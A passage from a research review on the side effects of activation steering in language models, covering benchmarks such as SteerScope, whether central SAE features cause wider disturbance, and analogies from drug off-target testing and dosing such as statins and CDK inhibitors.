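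When a language model grades the answers, a second judge is a useful check. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) used a revised judge prompt for the concept "evil" and concluded that reliable scores depend on the wording of such prompts. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to grade concepts, relevance and fluency. Earlier researchers had compared this judge with five people, who each scored 30 steered texts. The judge's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.58, about the same as people's scores correlated with each other (0.57). The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single human grader, and neither was very reliable. A second judge from another developer would show whether a result depends on one model's biases, though two models can share the same bias.

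### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues' test suite, SteerScope, appeared in October 2026 and covers more kinds of side effect than earlier benchmarks. AxBench, for example, doesn't explicitly test off-target concepts, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out. SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the text expresses the intended concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, and eleven measure side effects:

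| Area | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Language quality | Fluency |
| Capabilities | Relevance to the instruction, exact instruction-following, exam knowledge, language understanding, mathematics |
| Safety and reliability | Compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, truthfulness, and social bias in ambiguous and unambiguous questions |

The other three metrics measure whether steering still works in other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

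The researchers compared 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. They used 500 concepts for the less demanding tests and 50 for the more demanding ones. For each method with an adjustable dose, they tested up to 14 doses and plotted concept expression against a composite side effect, the average of the eleven degradations. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

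The main prompting baseline has a language model write a short instruction to include the concept, then adds it before the user's question. No activation-steering method on either model produced stronger concept expression than prompting without also producing a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which is trained to imitate the effect of a prompt and adjusts its steering strength at each token, raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the 9B model, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

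A separate test with 50 concepts and English prompts shows the trade-off for several methods on the 9B model. The researchers ran each adjustable method at the dose that gave it the best combined score for concept expression, relevance and fluency.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Relevance lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
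| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.52 |

The advantage of prompting depends partly on the prompt. The fixed prompt, an instruction to include the concept even if the answer made no sense, reduced relevance much more than A-PSR did for a similar gain.

The SAE features did badly, but SAE steering can do better than this. Yang and colleagues did not select features by output score, although doing so improved steering in Arad and colleagues' experiments. Features with high output scores are mostly near the end of a model, but Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the 2B model and only halfway through the 9B model.

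To check whether equal weighting of the eleven metrics had favoured prompting, the researchers tried a million random sets of weights for each model. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, no other method had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than the main prompting baseline. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89 per cent for the 2B model and 92 per cent for the 9B model. This result doesn't rule out methods that beat prompting on strength alone, so a developer who needs a stronger effect than the prompt can produce might still choose A-PSR and accept the side effects.

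The composite can also stay low when one side effect is severe. If steering made a model comply with every harmful request when it had previously refused them all, and changed nothing else, the composite would be 1 / 11 = 0.09, lower than A-PSR's 0.12. Improvements on some metrics also cancel losses on others. The individual metrics ranked the methods inconsistently, and the ranking by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

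Some weak steering strengths improved the 2B model's exam accuracy, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the direction. The strength was the same both ways, so it can't explain the difference alone, and the cause must involve the direction. The test doesn't show whether that cause was overlap or a feature with several functions.

Side effects also got worse when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. In the 2B model, the loss of relevance was larger for 11 of the 13 methods that steered well enough to compare, and the loss of fluency was larger for 9. The intended effect often hardly changed. With the HyperSteer method, the gain in concept expression was 0.79 in English and 0.80 in the other languages, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72, so a developer who tested only in English would have underestimated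 that loss by about half.

SteerScope doesn't measure how central the steered features are, so it can't show whether hubs cause more side effects. Its concepts come from a list of SAE features, and the main test is whether the text mentions them, so the results may not carry over to broader behaviours such as honesty.

### Fixed panels for drugs

Drug companies also have to decide which side effects to look for. They usually test a new molecule against a panel of proteins it is not supposed to affect before it reaches patients. In 2012, researchers from AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer proposed a panel of 44: 24 membrane receptors, eight ion channels, six enzymes, three transporters, two nuclear receptors and one kinase. *Challenging the status quo*, which proposes a framework for heart-safety testing, counts 30 of the 44 as relevant to the heart and blood vessels.

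Laboratories usually interpret the results using simple cut-offs. *Mutacin 1140 Lantibiotic Variants Are Efficacious Against Clostridium difficile Infection*, which used the panel to test new antibiotics, classed inhibition above 50 per cent as significant and needing tests at several doses. It classed inhibition between 25 and 50 per cent as weak to moderate. Most results in this lower range need repeating because they vary more between experiments.

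Companies use the panel by convention, though the law doesn't require it. According to Maciag and Karamyan, the only such test that both American and European regulators require for every drug is the one for hERG, the heart channel that terfenadine blocked. *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* reports that companies typically test about 70 to 200 proteins, which they choose by hand based on the literature, past results and the tests available. It uses genetic and drug data to identify 11,713 proteins with a plausible link to harm, and proposes a core panel of 500. The original 44 are equal in number to less than 0.4 per cent of the 11,713.

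A fixed panel of tests can have systematic gaps. Maciag and Karamyan examined 85 studies of new drugs and found that enzymes other than kinases made up only 11 per cent of the proteins tested, but are 31 per cent of the main targets of approved small-molecule drugs. About a fifth of the studies tested no such enzymes. One contractor did nearly 70 per cent of the testing, and its standard panel is the same as in 2012, which probably leaves many companies with the same gaps. *A proteomic platform to identify off-target proteins associated with therapeutic modalities* adds that existing panel tests work only for small molecules and peptides. Newer drugs that destroy proteins or silence genes need much broader screens.

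These panels also measure only off-target effects. A drug could affect none of the 44 proteins and still cause harm through its intended target, as erlotinib's rash shows. If central targets are dangerous because they have many functions, a protein panel would not detect that danger.

Checking a model's features is much easier than checking proteins. Once someone has trained an SAE for a later layer, a single pass through it gives the activation of every feature in its dictionary, so there is little reason to restrict the count to a small panel. The count still misses whatever the SAE failed to capture, and behavioural tests miss behaviours nobody thought to include. SteerScope's metrics cover a fixed set of eleven behaviours, so if developers start choosing steering methods by their SteerScope scores, side effects outside that set could go unnoticed.

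Drug companies partly solve this by testing in stages and adapting the later tests to the drug. They begin with a small panel of well-known hazards, then use a larger one that includes close relatives of the intended target. In Maciag and Karamyan's sample, researchers tested each kinase-targeting drug against more than 220 kinases on average. Someone steering a refusal feature could begin with a standard suite, then scan all the later features and write new tests for the ones that changed most. They could also test behaviours close to refusal, such as giving medical advice or disagreeing with the user.

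## Whether side effects grow with a feature's centrality

Testing a steered model for every possible side effect takes a lot of work, so developers would benefit from knowing in advance which features are risky. Centrality would be a useful warning sign if central features caused more side effects than peripheral ones with the same intended effect. Several 2026 studies test parts of this claim.

### A first-order estimate

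A simple approximation shows why a hub should disturb more features at a given dose. Let uⱼ(h) be the activation of a later feature j when the stream vector at the steered layer is h. Steering replaces h with h + αd. If the push is small, feature j changes by about

Δuⱼ ≈ α (gⱼ · d)

Here gⱼ is the gradient of uⱼ with respect to h. Its direction is the one in which j is most sensitive to changes in h, and its length is how sensitive j is in that direction. The change in j is the dose times gⱼ · d, the alignment between the steered direction and j's sensitivity.

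Suppose there are 40 later features, and a researcher counts those that change by more than 0.05. Feature A has an alignment of 0.3 with each of them, so at α = 1 each changes by 0.3 and the count is 40. Feature B has an alignment of 0.02 with each. At α = 1, each changes by 0.02 and the count is zero. At α = 4, each changes by 0.08 and the count is 40. B would therefore look peripheral at α = 1 and as well connected as A at α = 4.

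The same approximation gives the side effects at equal intended effect. Suppose the intended behaviour changes by s for each unit of dose. Changing it by T then takes a dose of T / s, and feature j changes by

Δuⱼ ≈ T (gⱼ · d) / s

If A moves the behaviour by 0.6 per unit of dose and B by 0.15, a change of 0.6 requires α = 1 for A and α = 4 for B. At these doses, both disturb all 40 features, but A changes each by 0.3 and B by 0.08. If B moved the behaviour by 0.04 per unit, it would need α = 15 and would change each feature by 0.3, as A does. A hub is therefore the worse target only if it causes larger side effects than the other feature for the same change in the intended behaviour.

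The approximation seems to work for strong connections and small pushes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used a first-order formula to estimate how strongly features in a conversation influence later ones, then added one unit of each source feature to test the estimates. They agreed substantially with the measured effects across 300 conversations. But the test covered only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so it doesn't show whether the estimate works for weak connections like B's.

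Larger pushes have less predictable effects. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered features at one, two and four standard deviations while a model answered multiple-choice questions. If responses were linear, the shift in the model's preference between answers would grow at every step, but it did so in only 51.8 per cent of 8,256 feature-question pairs. Three values in random order would rise at every step 17 per cent of the time, so the size of the push clearly mattered, but doubling it often did not increase the effect.

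### Predicting disturbance before steering

Duan tested whether statistics available before steering can predict how many later features the steering will disturb. The study covered 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction at α = 1 to the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. The feature was strongly active in some passages and weak or inactive in others.

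Two of the statistics are forms of centrality. Direction crowding is the average absolute cosine between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the SAE's dictionary, so it is roughly the feature's degree in a similarity graph. Co-activation breadth measures how many other features fire in the same passages, and how evenly, so it is close to the feature's degree in a co-activation graph.

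The other statistics don't measure centrality. A feature's direct effect on the output is the length of the vector you get by multiplying its direction by the model's final matrix. This ignores every later feature, so a feature with no later connections could score highly. Firing frequency and activation size describe how often a feature is active and how strongly. The geometric statistics also include the length of the vector the SAE uses to detect a feature, which doesn't measure the feature's connections to its neighbours.

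None of these is causal out-degree. The closest equivalent in the study is the outcome it measures, the number of later features that changed by more than 0.05. Duan's results therefore show whether hubs in a similarity or co-activation graph also tend to affect many later features.

In GPT-2, side effects grew with centrality to some extent. Crowding had a rank correlation of 0.466 with the number of disturbed features, the strongest of any single statistic in that model. The best predictor in both Llama and Pythia was the direct effect on the output, with correlations of 0.464 and 0.391 respectively. Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 22 per cent of the variation in rank.

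Duan also combined related statistics, fitted a model to four-fifths of the features and used it to predict the counts for the rest. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual counts.

| Statistics used | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Activation size | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Co-activation | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | – |
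| Geometry, including crowding | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Direct effect on the output | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| All except activation size | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Co-activation breadth predicted the count weakly, but it was better at predicting the effective number of later features moved, which is presumably high when steering spreads its effect evenly over many features. For that outcome it scored 0.21 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in Pythia, about twice as high as the next-best single group of statistics. In Gemma it scored 0.20, about the same as geometry. Duan's scores measure predictive accuracy and can be high whether the relationship is positive or negative, so they don't show that features with broader co-activation cause wider disturbance. In a larger SAE for Llama, features that fired alongside more others tended to change the token scores less (a correlation of −0.37).

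*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no significant correlation between how often a feature fired and its off-target effects. Across 67 features, off-target scores under positive and negative steering had a correlation of 0.71. Some features therefore had consistently larger off-target effects than others, but firing frequency did not explain the difference.

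The Llama result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one because the features did not all receive the same push. Directions in Llama's SAE vary in length, unlike those in the other three models' SAEs, and a longer direction gives a larger push at α = 1. A longer direction also tends to have a larger direct effect on the output. Direct effect correlated with the overall change in token scores at 0.672, more strongly than with the number of disturbed features. When Duan divided the number of disturbed features by the overall change in token scores, the score for direct effect fell from 0.51 to 0.32 and the score for geometry from 0.54 to 0.27. Much of the apparent link with side effects in Llama may therefore come from differences in the size of the push.

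The results were weakest in Gemma, where Duan's statistics improved on firing frequency by an average of 0.19 across eight measures of side effects and consistency, compared with 0.39 to 0.45 in the other models. They could not predict how consistent a Gemma feature's effect was when Duan ignored its sign (0.03). Gemma's features were less crowded, but a typical one fired alongside about 459 others, compared with 35 to 54 in the other models. Perhaps crowding matters less when directions are further apart, but Duan compared only four models with three types of SAE, so the cause could be the model, the SAE or both.

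### Choosing cleaner features

Duan next tested whether the predictions could help someone choose a feature to steer. After fitting the model to some features, Duan used it to pick groups of 25 to 32 other features that it predicted would be clean or messy but have similar effects on the output. A clean feature has a consistent effect and disturbs few later features for each unit of change in the token scores. Duan then steered the features in both groups on new passages.

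| Model | Consistency, clean and messy | Features disturbed per unit of effect, clean and messy | Reduction in disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 | 13% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.682, 0.707 | 4% (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174, 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433, 0.450 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220, 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209, 0.281 | 26% |

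GPT-2 is the most useful case for studying centrality because Duan selected its features by geometry alone. The reduction in disturbance was modest, and it was no longer significant after the stricter Holm correction or when Duan doubled the dose. For the other three models, Duan selected features using all the statistics except activation size, so crowding may have contributed little. Selecting by geometry alone reduced disturbance by 17 per cent in Llama, but this reduction was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

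The largest reduction, 26 per cent, was in Llama. The two groups there changed the token scores by almost the same amount, so a difference in the size of that change can't explain the reduction. But with an SAE four times as large, the reduction fell to 15 per cent and was not significant (p = 0.09). In Gemma, the clean group had slightly larger effects on the output, which accounts for part of its already small advantage.

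Matching features by their overall effect on the output still does not match them on intended effect, because Duan did not choose a behaviour to change.

### Crowded features need smaller doses

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, held the intended effect constant. For each feature, they looked for the smallest steering dose that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They tested between 75 and 300 features at a time, chosen because they were more active on such prompts than on neutral text and affected the output when steered.

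Crowded features tended to need smaller doses. The rank correlation between crowding and the required dose was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and between −0.29 and −0.51 at layers 20 and 22 of Gemma 2 2B. It was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, at about −0.2. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the dose among features that reached the target. The correlation also disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, where the chosen doses often made the text collapse.

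A likely reason is that steering a crowded feature also pushes the model along neighbouring directions, many of which also promote refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. The overlap that Duan found predicts side effects in GPT-2 can therefore also help produce the intended effect.

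Steering less strongly might even make the crowded feature the safer choice. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved an upper limit on the average spill-over from changing a feature, assuming that a model's features combine linearly. The part of the limit that depends on the intervention is proportional to the square of the steering strength, α², times the sum of squared cosines with the other features. This is similar to the collateral damage that Nguyen and colleagues defined.

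Suppose a crowded feature raises refusal by the required amount at α = 2 and an isolated one at α = 5, both common doses in Gemma 2 2B. The squared doses are 4 and 25, so this quantity is larger for the crowded feature only if its squared overlap is more than about six times that of the isolated one. But the limit is on the average spill-over, and the actual spill-over from a particular feature may be much smaller.

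Miller and colleagues also reduced overlap directly by retraining an SAE to keep its directions closer to right angles, then adapting Gemma 2 2B to work with it. When they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" in a maths problem with one associated with "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer. Across 12 features for first names, a stronger penalty on overlap made the changes more isolated, without significantly reducing accuracy on ordinary maths problems. This supports the claim that overlap causes side effects better than a correlation would, although the researchers had to retrain part of the model, and names are narrow concepts.

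Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work, so nobody knows whether crowded features had more or fewer side effects than others at the doses they needed. Their results on co-activation are also inconclusive. In the one Gemma condition where co-activation seemed to matter, 59 of the 75 features never fired on the reference prompts and so scored zero. Among the other 16, co-activation was not significantly linked to the required dose.

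### Behaviours that affect many others

Counting disturbed features doesn't show which behaviours change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured changes in behaviour directly. They tested 67 behaviours, ranging from showing empathy to making only small changes to code, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a steering direction from the difference between average activations. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the intended behaviour.

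The researchers steered with each of these directions at five doses spanning the widest range that kept the text coherent. They used 96 prompts of six kinds, including ambiguous requests, coding problems and requests that might be harmful. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each model wrote about 128,000 answers.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 per cent of the pairs tested in Gemma 3 4B and in about 50 per cent in the other two models. The median size of these side effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual dose, so the side effects did not come just from disturbing the model.

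Steering some behaviours had much wider effects than steering others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative, which means offering suggestions the user didn't ask for, changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. All three models had behavioural hubs of this kind, but the hubs differed between models, so a developer could not reuse one model's list of risky targets for another.

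A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in the side effects. It ranged from short, punchy answers to answers in which the model took more initiative, gave more examples and built up explanations step by step. Initiative probably affects so many behaviours partly because it lies near one end of this pattern, and many of the 67 behaviours involve saying more or saying less. A list with more safety behaviours might have given harmful-intent detection a higher count. Similar scoring rules do not fully explain the pattern, since the main pattern in answers written without steering explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance. Length explained no more than 19 per cent of the variance in the side effects.

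### Similarity and reach

A graph based on cosine similarity would have missed many of these effects. Cosine similarity is symmetric, but the effects of steering often were not. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs like this. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23 per cent.

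A direction with low cosine similarity to the refusal direction is not necessarily safe either. Across the three models, this similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal.

Similarity was more useful for predicting a direction's total side effects. Ong and colleagues combined each direction's similarities to the others into one score, much like its degree in a weighted similarity graph. They also used answers written without steering to estimate a matrix W that maps activations at the steered layer to those four or five layers later. For a steering direction v, Wv approximates the resulting change in the later activations, and its length measures how much the change shrinks or grows along the way. This resembles the first-order estimate, with W in place of the gradients. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the average side effect per unit of dose.

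| Model | Length of Wv | Length of Wv, with dose held constant | Similarity to other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

These correlations are the best evidence that side effects grow with something like centrality, since directions with more influence on later activations caused more side effects per unit of dose. The correlations in the middle column may be too low because the researchers used smaller doses for more disruptive directions, so controlling for dose also removes some real differences. In Gemma 3 4B, the remaining correlation was not quite significant (p = 0.054).

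But the difference almost disappears if each direction is used at the largest dose that keeps the text coherent. Ong and colleagues give the median side effect per unit of dose for three groups of directions in Gemma 3 12B. Multiplying each median by the width of that group's dose range gives the approximate total change in a behaviour's score.

| Dose range | Median side effect per unit of dose | Approximate change over the range |
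|---|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.02 | 5.03 | 0.20 points |
| −0.04 to 0.04 | 3.30 | 0.26 points |
| −0.06 to 0.06 | 2.24 | 0.27 points |

Per unit of dose, the most disruptive group of directions had more than twice the side effects of the least disruptive group, but its side effects over its whole dose range were slightly smaller. A developer who compared these directions at equal dose would have concluded that some were much riskier. Comparing them over their whole ranges still doesn't match them on intended effect, since they may have changed the behaviours they were meant to change by different amounts.

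### Side effects that depend on the affected behaviour

Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was affected than on the choice of steering target. This weakens the argument against steering hubs, which assumes that the choice of target largely determines the side effects.

| Share of the variance in effect size explained by | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
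|---|---|---|---|
| The affected behaviour alone | 45% | 34% | 49% |
| The steered behaviour alone | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| Both | 53% | 49% | 54% |

Some behaviours change easily no matter which behaviour the developer steers. Of the nine strongest side effects the researchers list for Gemma 3 4B, three were changes in initiative and three in how many examples the model gave. They appeared when the researchers steered behaviours as different as explaining a policy and making code more secure. Drug developers have a similar problem with the hERG heart channel, which many otherwise unrelated molecules block.

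Replacing a hub with a peripheral target may therefore help less than expected if a developer most wants to protect a sensitive behaviour. Knowing which behaviours are sensitive could be more useful. When Ong and colleagues ranked behaviours by how much they changed on average under other steering directions, 42 to 54 per cent of the top five were among the largest side effects of a new direction. For their forecast based on W, the figure was 25 to 34 per cent. The forecast was better at predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. Among its strongest predictions, the sign was correct 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign.

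The choice of steering target could still matter, because these figures measure one side effect at a time. A target that slightly increases the risk to every behaviour could do much more harm in total. The researchers also used smaller doses for disruptive directions, which would have reduced the share of the variance that the steered behaviour explained.

The scores come from a language model, and a second model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with them. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the first model's scores, and agreed with that model closely enough to meet the study's standard on only four. The steering directions are averages over prompts, so a behaviour with many side effects may involve dozens of SAE features, none of them a hub.

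### The missing direct test

Searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that ranked a language model's features by centrality in a causal graph and then compared the side effects of steering them at equal intended effect. Blogs and forums, where some interpretability research first appears, may contain one. The closest studies each lack at least one part of this design.

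| Study | Measure of centrality | Side effects measured | Equal intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov | Causal out-degree, in a model of cells | Later features changed by ablation | No |
| Duan | Crowding and co-activation | Later features changed by steering | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Crowding and co-activation | None | Yes |
| Ong and colleagues | Similarity and influence on later activations | Changes in 66 other behaviours | No |
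| The 2024 project on athletes and sports | Betweenness and degree in a correlation graph | None beyond the target answer | No |

Kendiukhov's work comes closest to testing whether side effects grow with centrality. In the smaller of the two Geneformer tracing studies, ablating one first-layer feature affected 8,028 features across the next 17 layers. But that count is also what makes the feature a hub, so a fair test of whether hubs cause more side effects needs a separate measure of harm, such as the SteerScope tests from Yang and colleagues.

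Researchers could build such a test from existing methods. They could trace every active feature in one layer of a small language model, as Kendiukhov did for Geneformer, and pair each hub with a peripheral feature that fires about as often and as strongly and can produce the same behaviour. They could then find the dose of each feature that changes this behaviour by a fixed amount, as Khan and colleagues did for refusal, and run the side-effect tests at that dose.

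Outside language models, some researchers already test which properties steering leaves unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments that steered the internal representations of abnormal recordings towards those of normal ones. The researchers used one set of classifiers to measure the intended change and another to measure properties that should have stayed the same. They trained both sets before steering and kept them fixed as they increased the steering strength.

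Some peripheral features might not produce the required effect at any dose that keeps the text coherent. Comparing features at doses with equal side effects would avoid this problem. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) did this with random directions, adjusting each one until it changed predictions on unrelated prompts as much as a real steering direction did. This worked for 94.7 per cent of the random directions, and those directions had almost no effect on the target behaviour. Researchers could likewise adjust a hub and a peripheral feature until both changed unrelated predictions by the same amount, then compare how far each moved the intended behaviour. If the hub moved it further, the hub would be the better target by that measure, despite its many connections.

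## How dose, place and timing change the risk of a central target

Premise 4 of the argument against central targets is that steering resembles the perturbations biologists have studied. Many of those were deletions, but a developer who steers a feature usually adjusts it, in one part of the model and for a limited time. Drugs are a closer match. Some act on proteins that an animal can't live without, and whether patients tolerate them depends on how strongly, where and for how long they act.

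### The therapeutic index

Pharmacologists compare the dose that helps with the dose that harms:

therapeutic index = TD50 / ED50

ED50 is the dose at which half of patients get the wanted effect, and TD50 is the dose at which half suffer a particular toxic effect. The therapeutic index is TD50 divided by ED50, so a drug with an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 100 mg has an index of 10.

The index uses only the midpoints of two curves, so drugs with the same index can differ in safety. Suppose the share of patients affected at dose D is Dⁿ / (Dⁿ + Mⁿ), where M is the midpoint and n is the steepness of the curve. At 40 mg, 94 per cent of patients benefit if n is 2 for the wanted effect. At the same dose, 14 per cent suffer the toxic effect if n is also 2 for that effect, compared with 2.5 per cent if n is 4.

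A target's centrality lowers the index only if it reduces TD50 by a larger factor than ED50. Suppose a hub feature produces the intended behaviour at α = 2 and unacceptable side effects at α = 20, while a peripheral feature produces them at α = 10 and α = 100. The hub needs a fifth of the dose for each effect, but both features have an index of 10. Ablating the features would not reveal these doses. Liu makes a similar comparison for single neurons in the control-window law, with the collapse of the text as the toxic effect.

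### Statins

Statins lower cholesterol by inhibiting an enzyme called HMG-CoA reductase. *High-Risk Polymorphisms Associated with the Molecular Function of Human HMGCR Gene* explains that this enzyme sets the rate of cholesterol production, which all animals need to live. Mouse embryos that lack the gene for this enzyme die very early.

A statin competes with the enzyme's normal raw material, so it slows the enzyme without stopping it. Liver cells respond to the resulting shortage of cholesterol by making more receptors for LDL, the particle that carries most of the cholesterol in blood, and these receptors pull LDL out of the bloodstream. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the cells correcting a partial shortage. It also helps that the liver takes up much of a swallowed dose before it reaches other tissues.

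*Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on statin side effects. It combined 19 blinded trials of statins against placebo, with 123,940 participants and a median follow-up of 4.5 years. Earlier analyses had established that statins cause some muscle problems and raise the risk of diabetes. Of 66 other side effects listed on product labels, only four were significantly more common with a statin: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling.

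Dose affected the liver test results. In trials that compared stronger with weaker statin treatment, 0.30 per cent of participants a year had abnormal levels of certain liver enzymes on the stronger treatment, compared with 0.14 per cent on the weaker. Much of the effect came from a high dose of atorvastatin, 80 mg a day. The researchers found no increase in liver failure, hepatitis or jaundice.

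Serious muscle disease occurs in about one of every 10,000 people who take statins for a year. Five years of effective treatment typically prevents heart attacks, strokes and similar events in about 1,000 of every 10,000 patients who already have vascular disease. Statins therefore clearly show that partially inhibiting a vital target can be safe. The result also weakens the studies that counted side effects on drug labels, since the drug may not cause many of the effects listed.

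### Broad and selective CDK inhibitors

Cyclin-dependent kinases (CDKs) are enzymes that drive cell division, and some also help cells read their genes. Mouse embryos without CDK1 die within days of conception. Mice can survive the loss of CDK4 or CDK6 alone, but embryos that lack both die late in development with severe anaemia.

Alvocidib, also called flavopiridol, was the first CDK inhibitor tested in patients. It blocks at least six CDKs, including CDK1 and CDK9, which many healthy cells need. In early trials, doctors infused it over one to three days. It did little against most solid tumours, and severe diarrhoea and low white-cell counts limited the dose.

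Changing the timing made the same drug more effective. In a later trial for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, doctors gave part of the dose over 30 minutes and the rest over four hours, to reach a high concentration in the blood quickly. Of 42 patients, 19 had a partial response. But the drug sometimes killed leukaemia cells so fast that their contents built up to toxic levels in the blood, and this became the new side effect that limited the dose.

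Palbociclib mainly inhibits CDK4 and CDK6. In PALOMA-2, a trial of 666 women with advanced breast cancer, adding it to hormone treatment extended the median time before the cancer progressed from 14.5 to 24.8 months. About two-thirds of the women who took it had a severe shortage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, but fewer than 2 per cent had the dangerous combination of this shortage and fever.

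The shortage of white blood cells is an on-target side effect, because dividing bone-marrow cells also use CDK4 and CDK6. Patients tolerate it because palbociclib mostly pauses these cells without killing them, and the cells recover during a week off after every three weeks of treatment. Selectivity and timing both contributed, but the comparison with alvocidib can't show how much each mattered, because the trials also involved different cancers.

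### Omomyc and MYC

The transcription factor MYC is a hub that acts on thousands of genes. Mouse embryos without it die about ten days into development, but mice with one working copy of the gene instead of the usual two are healthy, somewhat small and longer-lived than normal mice.

MYC has no good pocket for a small molecule, so researchers made a drug, Omomyc, from a shortened and slightly altered piece of MYC. MYC has to pair with a protein called MAX before it can switch genes on. Omomyc also pairs with MAX, and the resulting pairs occupy MYC's places on the DNA without switching the genes on. When researchers turned on Omomyc throughout the bodies of mice, lung tumours shrank. The skin and gut lining thinned, but recovered after the researchers turned Omomyc off.

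The first human trial gave weekly infusions of a MYC inhibitor to 22 people with advanced solid tumours. The most common side effect was a mild reaction to the infusion, and one patient had a side effect serious enough to count as dose-limiting. After nine weeks, doctors could assess 12 patients by scan, and eight of them had stable disease. These results suggest that some inhibition of MYC is tolerable. But the trial was small and had no comparison group, and the side effects may have been mild partly because the drug inhibited MYC only weakly. Doctors still have to show that a dose strong enough to treat cancer is equally safe.

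### Weak action on several targets

All three cases concern a drug with one target or a few related ones. *The efficiency of multi-target drugs* (Csermely, Ágoston and Pongor, 2005) argues that weak action on several targets can work better than strong action on one. Cells often have backup systems that make up for the loss of a single protein. Most links between a cell's molecules are also weak, so a weakly binding drug might be enough to change them. The paper's example is memantine, a weakly binding Alzheimer's drug that may have fewer side effects than strongly binding alternatives. *How to design multi-target drugs* (Korcsmáros, Szalay and colleagues) adds that accepting weak binding greatly increases the number of proteins a drug could act on.

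The quantitative support comes from a simulation by Ágoston, Csermely and Pongor, in *Multiple, weak hits confuse complex systems*. They measured damage to the gene-regulatory networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* as a fall in

network efficiency = Σ 1 / dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the length of the shortest path from gene i to gene j. If an attack lengthens a path from one step to two, that pair's contribution falls from 1 to 0.5.

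In *E. coli*, removing the most damaging node, which had 72 edges, reduced efficiency by 15 per cent. Removing half the edges of about four nodes, or weakening all the edges of five, did the same damage. In yeast, doing either to about three nodes did as much damage as removing the single most damaging node. That node had only 18 edges, although another had 71, so the number of edges was a poor guide to damage.

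Csermely and colleagues also say that several partial attacks can do more damage than removing a single node, even when they affect the same number of edges. The simulation supports this only in part. With 72 edges in *E. coli*, partial removal at several nodes reduced efficiency by 19.9 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for removing the single node. With 18 edges in yeast, the reductions were 3.4 and 6 per cent respectively. Weakening every edge of the chosen nodes, which is the closest match to a weakly binding drug, did about half as much damage as removing a single node in both networks. Weakening individually chosen edges across the network did slightly more damage than removing the node.

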